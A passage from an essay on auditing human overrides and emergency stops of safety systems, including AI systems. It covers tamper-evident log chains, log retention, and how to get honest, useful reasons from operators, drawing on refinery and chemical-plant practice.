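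The auditor cannot use the chain to detect an event that nobody logged. If the manager deletes entry 3 before its code reaches the auditor, the chain won't expose the deletion either, because the first two entries will still match. To correct a mistake in the second entry, the operator adds a fourth entry that refers to it. Engineers can keep customers' personal details in a separate file and put only that file's code in the chain, so that they can delete the details later without breaking the chain.

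The company must also keep the logs long enough. Ezell and colleagues suggest storing complete logs for a default period and extending it when an investigation needs them. They cite Anthropic, which kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default. A stop should extend the period automatically, because a complaint may arrive long after the default period ends.

### Three objections

Many people will write whatever protects them, and they can learn from a company's rules which reasons to avoid giving. For example, Chevron prohibits staff from bypassing critical protections during abnormal conditions to maintain production. The rule is sensible, but an operator who has broken it has a strong incentive to write "instrument fault" instead of the real reason.

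The form makes such a story harder to sustain. An operator who has ten seconds to speak has less time to invent one, and the saved screen may show that the instrument's reading matched its neighbour's. The refinery's demand for other signs of a fault gives investigators something to check. But a determined liar who knows the equipment could still pass all these tests. Honest people, meanwhile, need some assurance about who will read their words. Aviation limits the use of pilots' statements, and an employer can at least promise not to use an on-the-spot account for discipline unless there are signs of deliberate harm. Herrmann adds that employees need to know their colleagues and supervisors will give them credit for intervening.

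Habit may be harder to deal with than dishonesty. On an eight-page safety checklist completed before the Bayer start-up, a team answered "yes" when asked whether adequate operating procedures existed for the change, although nobody had finished revising them for the new control system. The people who approve forms can be just as careless. AIChE's *Temporary Instrumentation and Controls Bypass* (2018), guidance from an American chemical engineers' institute, warns that time pressure can lead them to take a "seems OK to proceed" attitude.

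The best remedy is to ask less often. AIChE recommends choosing safeguards that nobody normally has to bypass during a start-up, or having the system suspend and restore them automatically. For AI systems, a company could ask for a reason after every emergency stop but after only one in 20 routine overrides, chosen at random. A team that makes 400 overrides a month would answer 20 questions about them instead of 400. The company would lose the reasons for the rest, but 20 considered answers are probably more useful than 400 given without thought. Somebody also has to reply to the answers, because people soon stop explaining faults if nobody repairs them.

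The last objection, that nobody can explain a split-second act, is partly right. A trained operator may hit a stop button before forming any thought they could put into words, and may invent a reason if pressed for one. The operator therefore answers a prompt about what seemed to be happening rather than why they chose to act. Even someone who moved by reflex may remember a noise, a flashing number or a colleague's shout.

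If the person remembers nothing, "not sure" is the correct entry. The saved screen can still show what was in front of them, and colleagues who do not know the outcome can say how they would have interpreted it. Their answers are evidence of what a typical operator might have believed. Investigators should record these answers in the reconstruction and leave the "not sure" entry unchanged.
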